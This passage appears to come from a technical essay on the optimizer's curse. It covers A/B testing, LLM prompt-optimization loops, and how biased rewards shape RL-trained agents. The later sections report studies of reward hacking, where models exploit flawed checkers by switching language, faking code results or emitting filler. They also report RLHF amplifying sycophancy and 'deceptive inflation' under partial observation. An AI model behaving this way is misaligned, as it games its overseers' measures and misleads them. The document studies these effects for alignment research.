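Errors with a shared cause can still differ in size, though. In an example that Ben-Haim reprints from Smith and Winkler, the estimates for rival strategies for a research project all depend on one guess about the chance of technical success. If that guess is ten percentage points too high, it adds \$1 million to the estimate for a strategy that would earn \$10 million on success, and \$5 million to the estimate for one that would earn \$50 million, so it favors the more ambitious strategy. Similarly, an engineer who expects too many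 bookings will overrate the value of a faster database by more than that of a clearer error message.

### Corrections for different goals

A forecast can be wrong without causing a wrong choice, so improving the forecast need not improve the choice. Berman and colleagues tested this for A/B tests. They call the disappointment, $f_{\text{top}}-v_{\text{top}}$, the selective curse. They call the amount by which the top estimate exceeds the true value of the best version, $f_{\text{top}}-v_{\text{best}}$, the global curse. The regret is the selective curse minus the global curse, which averages $1.09-0.64=0.45$ in the ten-step example. If the engineer takes half a day off the top forecast after the agent has chosen, both curses shrink by half a day and the regret stays at 0.45.

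The selective curse matters to a company that wants to predict what its chosen version will earn, the global curse to one that wants to know how good the best available version is, and regret to one that only wants to pick the best version. Berman and colleagues simulated tests of two versions with 20 to 100 participants, split evenly between them, and repeated each test 20,000 times. They varied the true gap between the versions from 0 to 1 standard deviations of the individual outcomes (Cohen's $d$).

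Two of the corrections they compared did especially well at removing bias. Cross-fitting picks the winner on one half of the data and estimates its value on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the existing data, measures how much picking a winner inflates the estimate in those samples, and subtracts that amount. Their recommendations depend on both the goal and the gap:

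| True gap ($d$) | To predict the chosen version's value | To estimate the best version's value | To choose the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Makes no difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |

Correction is unnecessary for large gaps because the better version nearly always wins and there is little inflation to remove.

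The uncorrected estimate did best on regret because regret depends only on which version the company picks. The bootstrap changes the reported value after the company has picked a version, so it leaves the regret unchanged. Cross-fitting makes things worse because each half of the data has to pick a winner by itself. With $n$ participants per version, a true gap of $\Delta$ and individual outcomes with an SD of $\sigma$, the expected regret is

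$$\Delta\;\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where the second factor is the chance of picking the worse version. If $d$ is 0.5 and 20 people see each version, that chance is about 6 percent. Using half the data to pick raises it to 13 percent.

The formula also shows why regret tends to be small. The company is most likely to pick the worse version when the two are nearly equally good, and then it loses little by doing so. Average regret is at most 0.17 times the SD of the difference between the two estimates. Average disappointment reaches 0.40 times that SD when the versions are equally good.

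Berman and colleagues got similar results when they matched the simulation to data from Optimizely, a commercial A/B testing platform on which 82 percent of the versions had no effect. When they divided 5,700 visitors among two to ten versions, the uncorrected estimate again had the lowest regret. Cross-fitting removed the most bias when there were few versions, but the bootstrap and shrinkage, which moves each estimate toward the average, became more competitive as the number of versions grew.

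These results don't show that an overseer can ignore the curse when choosing. Every version in the simulations had the same number of participants, so the estimates were about equally reliable and the raw ranking was already the best one. Shrinkage could not have lowered the regret, because it moved all the estimates toward the average by the same proportion, so it didn't change their order. The simulations leave out cases like titotal's speculative programs, where the raw ranking picked the wrong program most of the time.

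The simulations also measured regret only among the tested versions, while companies often have to decide whether the winner should replace their current version. Berman and colleagues warn that correcting the winner's estimate can make that decision harder. Removing bias usually adds random variation, sometimes so much that the company can no longer tell whether switching is worthwhile. Halving the forecasts in the backlog example doesn't add this variation, because the engineer knows the forecasts' reliability and doesn't have to estimate the correction from a small sample.

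### Regressional Goodhart

Researchers on AI safety usually discuss this effect as a form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy, such as a value forecast, can diverge from the goal when someone selects for the proxy.

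Regressional Goodhart is the form of Goodhart's law that matches the optimizer's curse. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest are not as good as their height would suggest.

The other three involve more than noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it used to, as when an engineer whose forecasts are good for small changes has to rate a complete rewrite. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. If good proposals have tended to be long, the developers might require longer ones and get the same steps with more text. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals exploits the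 proxy, for example by writing proposals that hide their flaws from the engineer.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four kinds because a higher proxy still means a better expected result, at least in the simple case. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental kind and write that it "cannot be avoided", but *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest to beat, by using Bayes. The first claim is right about regret and the second about disappointment. A Bayesian who knows the prior and the forecasts' reliability can remove the disappointment entirely and rank familiar and unfamiliar steps correctly by expected value. But the forecasts still contain noise, so the agent will sometimes miss the best step, and its average regret stays above zero.

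The claim that a higher proxy means a better result depends on equal reliability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models optimized against a reward model, which is trained to score an agent's outputs. Under the same best-guess formula for regressional Goodhart, the paper derives that the "gold" reward, which stands in for the true value, must always rise with the proxy. In the experiments, the gold reward did not always rise. The paper concludes that either the noise doesn't fit the formula's assumptions or other kinds of Goodhart were also present.

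Mixing familiar and unfamiliar steps is enough to violate those assumptions. Suppose half of the proposals are familiar, with a reliability of 0.8, half are unfamiliar, with a reliability of 0.2, and the engineer's forecasts don't indicate which is which. Proposals with a forecast of 2.25 are then worth 0.86 days on average, but those with a forecast of 3.5 are worth only 0.80, because about 70 percent of the proposals at the lower forecast are unfamiliar, compared with 95 percent at the higher one. So a higher forecast can mean a worse step on average, even though every error is normally distributed and averages zero. The reversal is slight in this example, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it can be strong when very large errors aren't rare enough.

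## Measured overestimates in language models that revise their own instructions

Some AI systems improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions, the text a model reads before each task. The system scores a new version on a small set of tasks and keeps it if it beats the old one. The score serves as the value forecast, and the true value is the model's accuracy with those instructions on all tasks of that kind. Researchers can measure that accuracy closely by running the model on hundreds of further tasks, which lets them test the selection formula directly. Litao Hu and Yutong Tang did this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

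### A loop that keeps the best rewrite

Their loop starts from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each generation, a language model receives the current instruction, a description of the task and four mistakes made under that instruction, and produces four rewrites. The same model then attempts a fixed selection set of tasks under each rewrite. The best-scoring rewrite replaces the current instruction, called the incumbent, if it scores higher. Most runs lasted 20 generations and reused one selection set throughout, as most such systems do.

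Hu and Tang mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The models sorted questions into 50 types (the TREC dataset), sorted bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solved grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 held-out tasks, which the loop did not use to choose rewrites or find mistakes.

The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, at least on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and the task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Rewrites by stronger models were about as likely to do harm as those by weaker ones.

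### How much of the winner's lead is real

According to the formula for the best of K, the real fraction of the top rewrite's lead over the average rewrite should equal the reliability. To check this, Hu and Tang divided the held-out tasks into two parts, picked each generation's best rewrite on the first part and measured its lead again on the second. They did this in nine settings, with 8 to 256 tasks in the first part. The predicted fraction differed from the observed one by 0.064 on average. Replacing the bell curve with the actual distribution of the rewrites' effects reduced the difference to 0.034.

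The bell-curve version was too optimistic in cases where a few rewrites were disastrous. Disastrous rewrites increase the spread of true values, which raises the calculated reliability, but they don't make the leading candidates easier to tell apart.

With 16 selection tasks, between 1 and 51 percent of the winner's lead over its generation's average was real. A rewrite that scored 10 points above the average was therefore really better by about 0.1 to 5 points.

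This check took the spread of true values from the held-out data, which an ordinary loop doesn't have. But a loop can estimate how reliable its scores are from its own records, by comparing how much the rewrites' scores differ with how much they would differ by chance. Correcting the winners' leads this way brought their average within 0.6 points of the truth at 16 tasks, compared with 5.0 points without the correction. The estimate from any single run was much less precise.

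### Errors shared through the incumbent

The loop compares each rewrite with the incumbent, so two errors enter the measured gain:

$$\text{measured gain}=\text{true gain}+\text{error}_{\text{rewrite}}-\text{error}_{\text{incumbent}}$$

The incumbent's error shifts all four rewrites' measured gains equally, so it can affect whether the loop accepts the top-ranked rewrite but not which rewrite ranks first. Hu and Tang estimated that 40 to 56 percent of the error variance in the measured gains was common to a generation's rewrites.

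Rewrites can also share errors because they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) examined pools of 105 to 111 candidate prompts and found that each pool behaved like only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. A correction that treated every prompt as independent overshot so far that it was worse than no correction.

Accepting a rewrite only when it scores higher than the current instructions adds a second round of selection. Suppose a single rewrite lowers accuracy by one SD of the measurement error. The loop accepts it only if the error is above +1 SD, and errors that large average 1.53 SDs. If accepted, the rewrite therefore has an average recorded gain of 0.53 SDs, even though it lowered accuracy by one SD.

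Hu and Tang allowed for this effect using the distribution of true gains from separate pilot runs. For rewrites accepted in the first generation, they calculated an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 selection tasks and observed 9.1. The calculated and observed values were 3.8 and 3.2 with 64 tasks, and 1.3 and 0.1 with 256. The averages match closely at 16 tasks because large errors in both directions offset each other. For example, the calculation gave 7.0 points on Banking77, where the observed value was 12.9, and 5.9 for the smaller model on TREC, where it was 1.9. Each of these averages covers only four to six acceptances.

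### Lock-in

When a rewrite is accepted with a score inflated by luck, later rewrites are compared with that inflated score. Suppose an instruction would solve 10 of 16 tasks on average but happened to solve 12 on the selection set. A later rewrite that averages 11 and also scores 11 on the selection set is a real improvement, but the loop rejects it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It is weaker if the new rewrite benefits from the same luck, as a small edit might by solving the same tasks.

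Luck did inflate incumbents' scores more over time. In the last ten generations of the main study, their scores on 16 tasks were 13.6 points too high, after adjusting for how easy the set had been for the starting instruction. With 256 tasks, they were 1.7 points too high. When a rewrite replaced an already selected incumbent, its measured gain was also less inflated than it would have been on fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the overestimate was 5.2 points instead of a calculated 9.7. This would be expected if the incumbent's inflated score cancels part of the luck in the next winner's score, though Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

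It is less clear that lock-in does much harm. In earlier runs with 256 selection tasks, only 1.7 percent of late rewrites scored above the incumbent on those tasks, while 16 percent had higher held-out accuracy. But most of that 16 percent were ahead by less than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so many may not have been better.

Lock-in may even help when most proposals are harmful, because it makes the loop less likely to accept a bad rewrite. In one small comparison on TREC, Hu and Tang drew 64 new selection tasks every generation instead of reusing the old ones. Over three runs, the loop accepted 33 rewrites with new tasks and 16 with reused tasks, and its average real gain was 14.4 points with new tasks and 21.3 with reused ones. The loops with new tasks also had fewer usable rewrites to choose from, so the new tasks may not explain the whole difference.

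### Five hypotheses and two corrections

Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses before starting their main study, which covered four combinations of model and task with eight runs for each method. Plain acceptance means keeping the best rewrite whenever it scores above the incumbent:

| Hypothesis | Result (accuracy points, ± standard error) |
|---|---|
| A larger selection set gives larger real gains | Supported on TREC (+10.5 ± 2.6 and +6.4 ± 0.7), not on GSM8K (+1.6 ± 2.2) |
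| A larger selection set makes the final score less inflated | Supported in three settings, just short of significance on Banking77 |
| With 16 tasks, plain acceptance lowers accuracy on Banking77 | Not supported (−0.6 ± 0.7) |
| A Bayesian rule beats plain acceptance | Not supported (−2.1 ± 1.1) |
| Select-then-confirm beats plain acceptance | Not supported (−1.6 ± 1.2) |

The clearest result was that the final scores were inflated. The final instruction's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the loops with 16 tasks appeared to gain 12.5 points, but true accuracy hardly changed.

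The Bayesian rule accepts a rewrite only if the best guess of its true gain is positive. If rewrites change accuracy by $m$ on average, with an SD of $s$, and the errors are independent with an SD of $e$, the measured gain must exceed

$$-m\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

In the pilot runs, later rewrites for the smaller model on TREC had an average effect of −9.4 points, with an SD of 7.1. With an error SD of 8 points, a rewrite would need a measured gain of about 12 points, or two extra correct answers out of 16, for its expected true effect to be positive. The rule Hu and Tang used also allowed for the shared error.

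The Bayesian rule did work for single decisions on fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, plain acceptance lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better. It accepted a rewrite in 8 percent of decisions, compared with 44 percent for plain acceptance. The rewrites it accepted were harmful about as often as those plain acceptance let through, so it helped mainly by accepting fewer rewrites.

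Over whole runs, that advantage disappeared. The 95 percent interval for the difference from plain acceptance ran from −4.3 to +0.1 points, so any average benefit is probably very small. The Bayesian rule did significantly worse on GSM8K, but its prior there came from a single pilot run. Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the selection set may already make plain acceptance cautious, through lock-in. Further caution would then prevent fewer mistakes while still blocking real improvements.

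Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. Luck in the first comparison doesn't carry over to the second, but with 16 tasks each half contains only eight. Cross-fitting had the same weakness in A/B tests. With 16 tasks, a conventional significance test was even stricter, accepting three rewrites in 32 runs, and the real gains on TREC were 7.4 and 12.3 points smaller than with plain acceptance.

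An earlier study, *PACE* (Shawn, 2026), was more favorable to strict rules. It proposed a test in which wealth starts at 1, grows by half whenever only the rewrite solves a task, and shrinks by half whenever only the incumbent does. The loop accepts the rewrite if the wealth reaches 20. In runs where no real gain was available, plain acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. With the test, loops accepted almost nothing and stayed near their starting accuracy.

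Hu and Tang saw similar losses in their exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones. On 16 tasks, the test requires at least eight more wins than losses, which even a good rewrite rarely achieves. The test guarantees a false-acceptance probability of at most 5 percent for one fixed candidate on fresh tasks. Choosing the best of four candidates first or reusing the tasks invalidates this guarantee.

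### GEPA and MIPROv2

The overstatement also appears in optimizers that other researchers built for practical use. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an optimizer of the same name, in which a language model studies records of failed attempts and revises the prompt. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts and returns the one with the best average score on a reused validation set. MIPROv2 builds on the optimizer in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024). It first proposes a set of instructions, then searches among them using a statistical model of their scores.

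Hu and Tang ran both with newer Qwen models and compared the gain on the validation set with the gain on 600 held-out tasks, averaging over five runs:

| Optimizer and dataset | Validation tasks | Gain on validation set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
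| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation tasks, GEPA overstated its gain on TREC by more than 26 points, yet its real gain was about the same as with 256. Scoring a candidate on fewer tasks is cheaper, so the same budget produced 91 candidates instead of 9, and the wider search seems to have made up for the noisier choice. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions in both cases, and there the larger set doubled the real gain on TREC. For GEPA, then, the small set caused disappointment without a worse result, while for MIPROv2 it caused both. (Agrawal and colleagues reported their own gains on separate test sets, so this inflation doesn't affect them.)

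The best-of-K formula predicted how the overstatement changed with the number of tasks and candidates, but not its exact size. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction, probably because validation scores had already influenced which candidates GEPA developed further. For MIPROv2 on TREC with 16 tasks, the formula predicted 9.0 points, but the actual overstatement was 5.5.

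Other studies found overstatements of varying size. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran two optimizers on a set of math problems, and each improved its validation score by 6.0 points. GEPA compared three candidates on 100 problems, for which luck alone would typically produce a gain of 1.9 points, and most of its gain carried over to new problems. SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice for the model, made 20 comparisons on 50 problems, for which luck alone would typically produce 6.2 points, and its gain shrank to 0.4 on new problems. The formula for equally good actions, $e\,\kappa_K$, gives nearly the same figures for luck, 2.0 and 6.3.

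A large validation gain doesn't guarantee improvement on new questions either. In another of their runs, SkillOpt's score on a question-answering task rose by 15.6 points on the selection set but fell by 3.2 on new questions. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports a smaller gap for an optimizer that tried at most three revisions. Its average gain over 17 revised prompts was 7.9 points in validation and 5.2 on held-out tests.

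### Checking the gain on unused tasks

The simplest remedy Hu and Tang tested corrects the reported gain without changing the loop's choices. They scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection. For a loop with 16 selection tasks, this increased the number of evaluations by about a tenth. It removed the average bias and cut the root-mean-square error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Since the average true gain was only 6.2 points, 64 tasks are too few to reliably determine whether a particular run improved. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same separation of selection and evaluation repeatedly, using part of a fresh set of tasks to weight the final candidates and the rest to evaluate them.

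Shrinking the gains with the loop's own reliability estimate also removed most of the average bias, and it requires no extra tasks. Within individual settings, though, biases of −8.5 to +5.8 points remained. The correction uses differences between rewrites, so it can't detect an error that they all share through the incumbent.

The hospital's engineer can't run such an audit on a value forecast, because the outcome is months away and depends on many other steps. The errors also differ. A score on 16 tasks is wrong mainly because of which tasks are in the set, so using 16 times as many reduces the error to about a quarter. An engineer who overrates database work because of a mistaken belief about the hospital's needs may repeat the mistake in every forecast, and averaging more of those forecasts won't remove it. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) is a slightly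 closer comparison, because a noisy judge scored the agent's work. The gain was again smaller on 500 held-out tasks than on the 24 used for selection, but both figures came from the same scoring method, so comparing them would not have revealed a consistent error by the judge.

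## How training turns forecast bias into behavior

The formula for the best of K describes a single choice from a list of forecasts, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the policy slightly after each of many thousands of ratings. Over a long project, the engineer might rate hundreds of proposals to rewrite database code and hundreds more to add tests, and training changes how often the agent proposes each kind of step. Errors that vary from one rating to the next tend to average out, but if the engineer consistently overrates or underrates one kind of step, the agent can learn to propose it too often or too rarely.

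### Fresh errors and recurring errors

Suppose the engineer overrates database work by half a day on average, and each forecast also has a fresh random error with a standard deviation of one day. On any one morning, the random error is usually larger than the bias. Over 400 forecasts for database work, though, the random errors typically average about 0.05 days, while the bias is still half a day.

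The optimizer's curse then applies to kinds of action instead of individual ones. If the engineer rates each kind $n$ times, the error in its average forecast has the variance

$$e^2=e_{\text{bias}}^2+\frac{e_{\text{fresh}}^2}{n}$$

Suppose the true values of ten kinds of step have an SD of one day, and the engineer's biases toward them average zero, with an SD of half a day. If training favors the kind with the highest average forecast, the best-of-K formula gives an overestimate of 1.28 days after one rating of each kind and 0.36 days after a hundred of each. More ratings can't bring it below 0.34 days, because averaging doesn't reduce the biases.

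An error common to every kind of step cancels in training, just as it does when the engineer compares two steps directly, because training algorithms usually compare each reward with a baseline. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, the model makes several attempts at the same task. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt $i$ from its reward $r_i$:

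$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{average reward of the group}}{\text{SD of the group's rewards}}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. An error shared by every attempt in a group shifts the group average as much as it shifts each reward, so the advantages stay the same. "Overrating database work" therefore has to mean overrating it relative to the alternatives.

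### How much random error training tolerates

Most experiments on reward errors use automatic checkers, such as a program that compares a model's final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when the checker is sometimes wrong. If it accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of correct ones, purely by chance, then a wrong answer earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct one earns $1-\rho^-$. Subtracting the baseline leaves only the difference between them:

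$$1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

With both error rates at 20 percent, the difference is 0.6. Correct answers still earn more, so training should move in the right direction, but more slowly. (Chance errors shrink the difference here because a checker can only err downward on a correct answer and upward on a wrong one. An engineer's forecast can be too high or too low for any step, so random errors in it need not shrink the difference between good steps and bad ones.)

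Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study, experimenters reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a math test. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9 percent.

This tolerance has limits. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when the experimenters reversed only 30 percent of the rewards. In another study, which used a fixed training length and a KL penalty, random reversals lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. A KL penalty lowers the training objective as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a starting policy. Random reversals weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the policy can settle closer to the starting policy, and longer training may not recover the lost accuracy.

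Test scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the rewards measure. One Qwen math model gained 21.4 points on the same test after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Some researchers think the training algorithm amplified a useful habit the Qwen model already had, while others think the model had already seen the test questions. Either way, the gain is not evidence that the rewards were informative.

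### How a reward model makes random errors permanent

Random errors average out only if the overseer makes a new one each time. Human ratings are expensive, so developers often collect a limited number, train a reward model to predict them, and freeze that model while the policy trains. Suppose the engineer rated only one proposal to replace the scheduler, and happened to be in a good mood that morning. A reward model fitted to that rating may turn the engineer's random error into a systematic bias, scoring every similar proposal too high no matter how many the agent makes.

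A reward model can also learn accidental patterns in the ratings, such as a preference for longer responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced biases in widely used reward models to such patterns in their training data, and concluded that standard training can magnify even subtle ones.

Ordinary programs make repeatable errors too. Gupta and Joshi mention a math checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more. A model that makes this error through careless rounding would earn the full reward every time.

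### The size of the effect

With a KL penalty, it is possible to calculate how far a bias will shift the agent's behavior. Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the starting policy and $\pi(a)$ its probability after training. Training then tries to maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\;-\;\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the policy has not changed and grows as the policy moves away from $\pi_0$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and has the same units as the reward.

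To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)}+\beta\ln Z$. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\ln Z\;-\;\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

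Now suppose the overseer overrates every action of one kind by $b$. This multiplies the weight of each of those actions by $e^{b/\beta}$ and leaves all other weights unchanged. The odds of that kind of action (its probability divided by the probability of all other actions) therefore rise by the same factor.

For example, suppose all steps are really equally valuable and the starting policy proposes database work 10 percent of the time, so the odds are 1 to 9. The engineer overrates database work by $b=0.5$ days, and $\beta$ is 0.25 days. The factor is $e^{2}\approx7.4$, which raises the odds from 0.11 to 0.82 and the share of database work to 45 percent. If the engineer underrated database work by half a day instead, the same factor would reduce its share to 1.5 percent. A weaker penalty makes both effects larger:

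| Penalty strength $\beta$ (days) | Factor $e^{0.5/\beta}$ | Share if overrated by half a day | Share if underrated by half a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% | 3.9% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% | 0.07% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that this becomes extreme at commonly used settings. With $\beta=0.001$, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely outputs more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other in the optimal policy. Training that stops early moves the policy toward this ratio without reaching it.

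The project loses no time from this shift if all steps are equally valuable. But if database work really saves a quarter of a day less than other steps, accurate forecasts with $\beta=0.25$ would reduce its share to 3.9 percent. If the overseer overrates it by half a day, its share rises to 23 percent instead, and the project loses an average of 0.05 days per step. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss would be 0.14 days per step.

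A frozen reward model can produce the same shift even if its errors for a kind of step average zero. Suppose its errors differ from one unfamiliar step to another, following a normal distribution with an SD of $e$. The optimal policy multiplies the weight of each step by $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, and the average of that factor is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{e^2}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

Unfamiliar steps as a group therefore gain as much probability as if the overseer had overrated all of them by $e^2/2\beta$. When the errors have an SD of half a day and $\beta=0.25$, this equals half a day. If the scores for all other steps are accurate, the share of unfamiliar steps rises from 10 to 45 percent, as it did with a real bias in their favor. This is the optimizer's curse again, because the policy concentrates on the steps that the reward model happens to overrate. Errors of the same size drawn afresh for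 each score would not have this effect, because training responds to each step's average reward. The calculation assumes many different unfamiliar steps and enough training to find the overrated ones.

### Which errors training finds

The agent can only learn to exploit an error it comes across. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens by training small Qwen and OLMo models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They started with a perfect checker and introduced one type of error at a time, so they could compare the reward the model received with the reward it deserved.

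Random errors mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format had the same effect, because the models learned to write those answers another way. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only slowed the models down. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words until the language detector no longer recognized the text as English.

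Checkers that accepted wrong answers did more lasting damage. One accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. Within about 50 steps, nearly all wrong answers were close enough to pass, so greater accuracy earned little extra reward and the models stopped improving. Another checker gave full reward to any response containing a particular word. Accuracy stalled at 64 percent when the word was "Certainly" and fell below 1 percent when it was "python", compared with 86 percent under the perfect checker.

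"Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because they came with different behavior. A model that opens with "Certainly" can still do the arithmetic, but the models rewarded for "python" began to write code they could not run and make up the result. Egashira and colleagues measured how common each trigger phrase was before training and whether responses containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they were typical of worse responses and to a plateau if they were typical of better ones. Rare phrases typical of worse responses usually disappeared before the model could learn to exploit them.

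The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. When the experimenters halved the range accepted by the checker that allowed close answers, and put all of that range on one side of the correct answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start but did more harm. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

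Accidental errors can have the same results. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve responses that opened the way a chain of reasoning typically does. After training against this judge, the policy produced only the words "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its outputs. By contrast, a set of programming tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on new problems. Over 800 steps, the model did not learn to produce more of these wrong programs.

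In the hospital project, a step that the engineer underrates is like a rejected format if it has a good substitute. For example, if the engineer dislikes one testing tool, the agent can write the same tests with another. But if the engineer underrates all testing, the agent will test less and have no other way to find bugs.

### What the agent learns from optimism and pessimism

An overseer who is too optimistic about ambitious plans will train an agent to propose them more often, including when a small fix would help more. If the overseer rates confident reports higher, the agent will learn to leave out caveats, even accurate ones.

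The best-documented bias of this sort is toward agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. They collected questions in which a user expresses a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

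They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model favored agreement, and less often on the others. The direction of the bias in the scores thus predicted the direction in which behavior changed. The mathematics also implies that the change is largest when the starting model is undecided, and small when it almost never agrees with a false belief, because training then has little agreement to amplify.

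Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. An engineer who rates steps toward their own plan is in a similar position.

Pessimism mostly leads the agent to avoid things. There is good evidence that people underrate unfamiliar writing, at least. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, compared 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, where "typical" means that a language model without feedback training considers it more probable. Zhang and colleagues describe the reward as the true value plus $\alpha\ln\pi_0(a)$, and estimate $\alpha$ at about 0.6. With that reward, the optimal policy is proportional to

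$$\pi_0(a)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\text{true value}(a)/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, for example, the exponent is 2, so a response that was ten times rarer than an equally good one becomes a hundred times rarer.

Some of this caution may be justified. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges also rate text higher when it is easy for them to predict, but notes that improbable text is often defective. An engineer may likewise be right to distrust most unusual proposals but still underrate the good ones.

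Pessimism is harder to notice than optimism because the agent rarely does the work that the engineer underrates. If the engineer overrates database work and the agent does it in 45 percent of 400 steps, the engineer has 180 chances to see that it helps less than expected. If the engineer underrates it and the agent does it in 1.5 percent of steps, the engineer sees it only six times and has little experience to correct the low opinion.

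### An evaluator who sees only part of the work

Recurring errors can also come from not seeing everything the agent does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed RLHF with an evaluator who sees only part of what happened, such as a log file, and guesses the rest. For any course of events, the overestimation error is the amount by which the evaluator overrates the result, or zero if the evaluator doesn't overrate it. The underestimation error is the amount by which the evaluator underrates it, or zero. Averaged over everything a policy does, these give

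$$\text{apparent value}=\text{true value}+\text{overestimation}-\text{underestimation}$$

Training on the evaluator's judgments maximizes apparent value. Lang and colleagues define two ways the resulting policy can differ from the best policy. In deceptive inflation, overestimation and apparent value are both higher than under the best policy. In overjustification, underestimation is lower, but so is true value, because the agent spends too much effort proving that it did good work.

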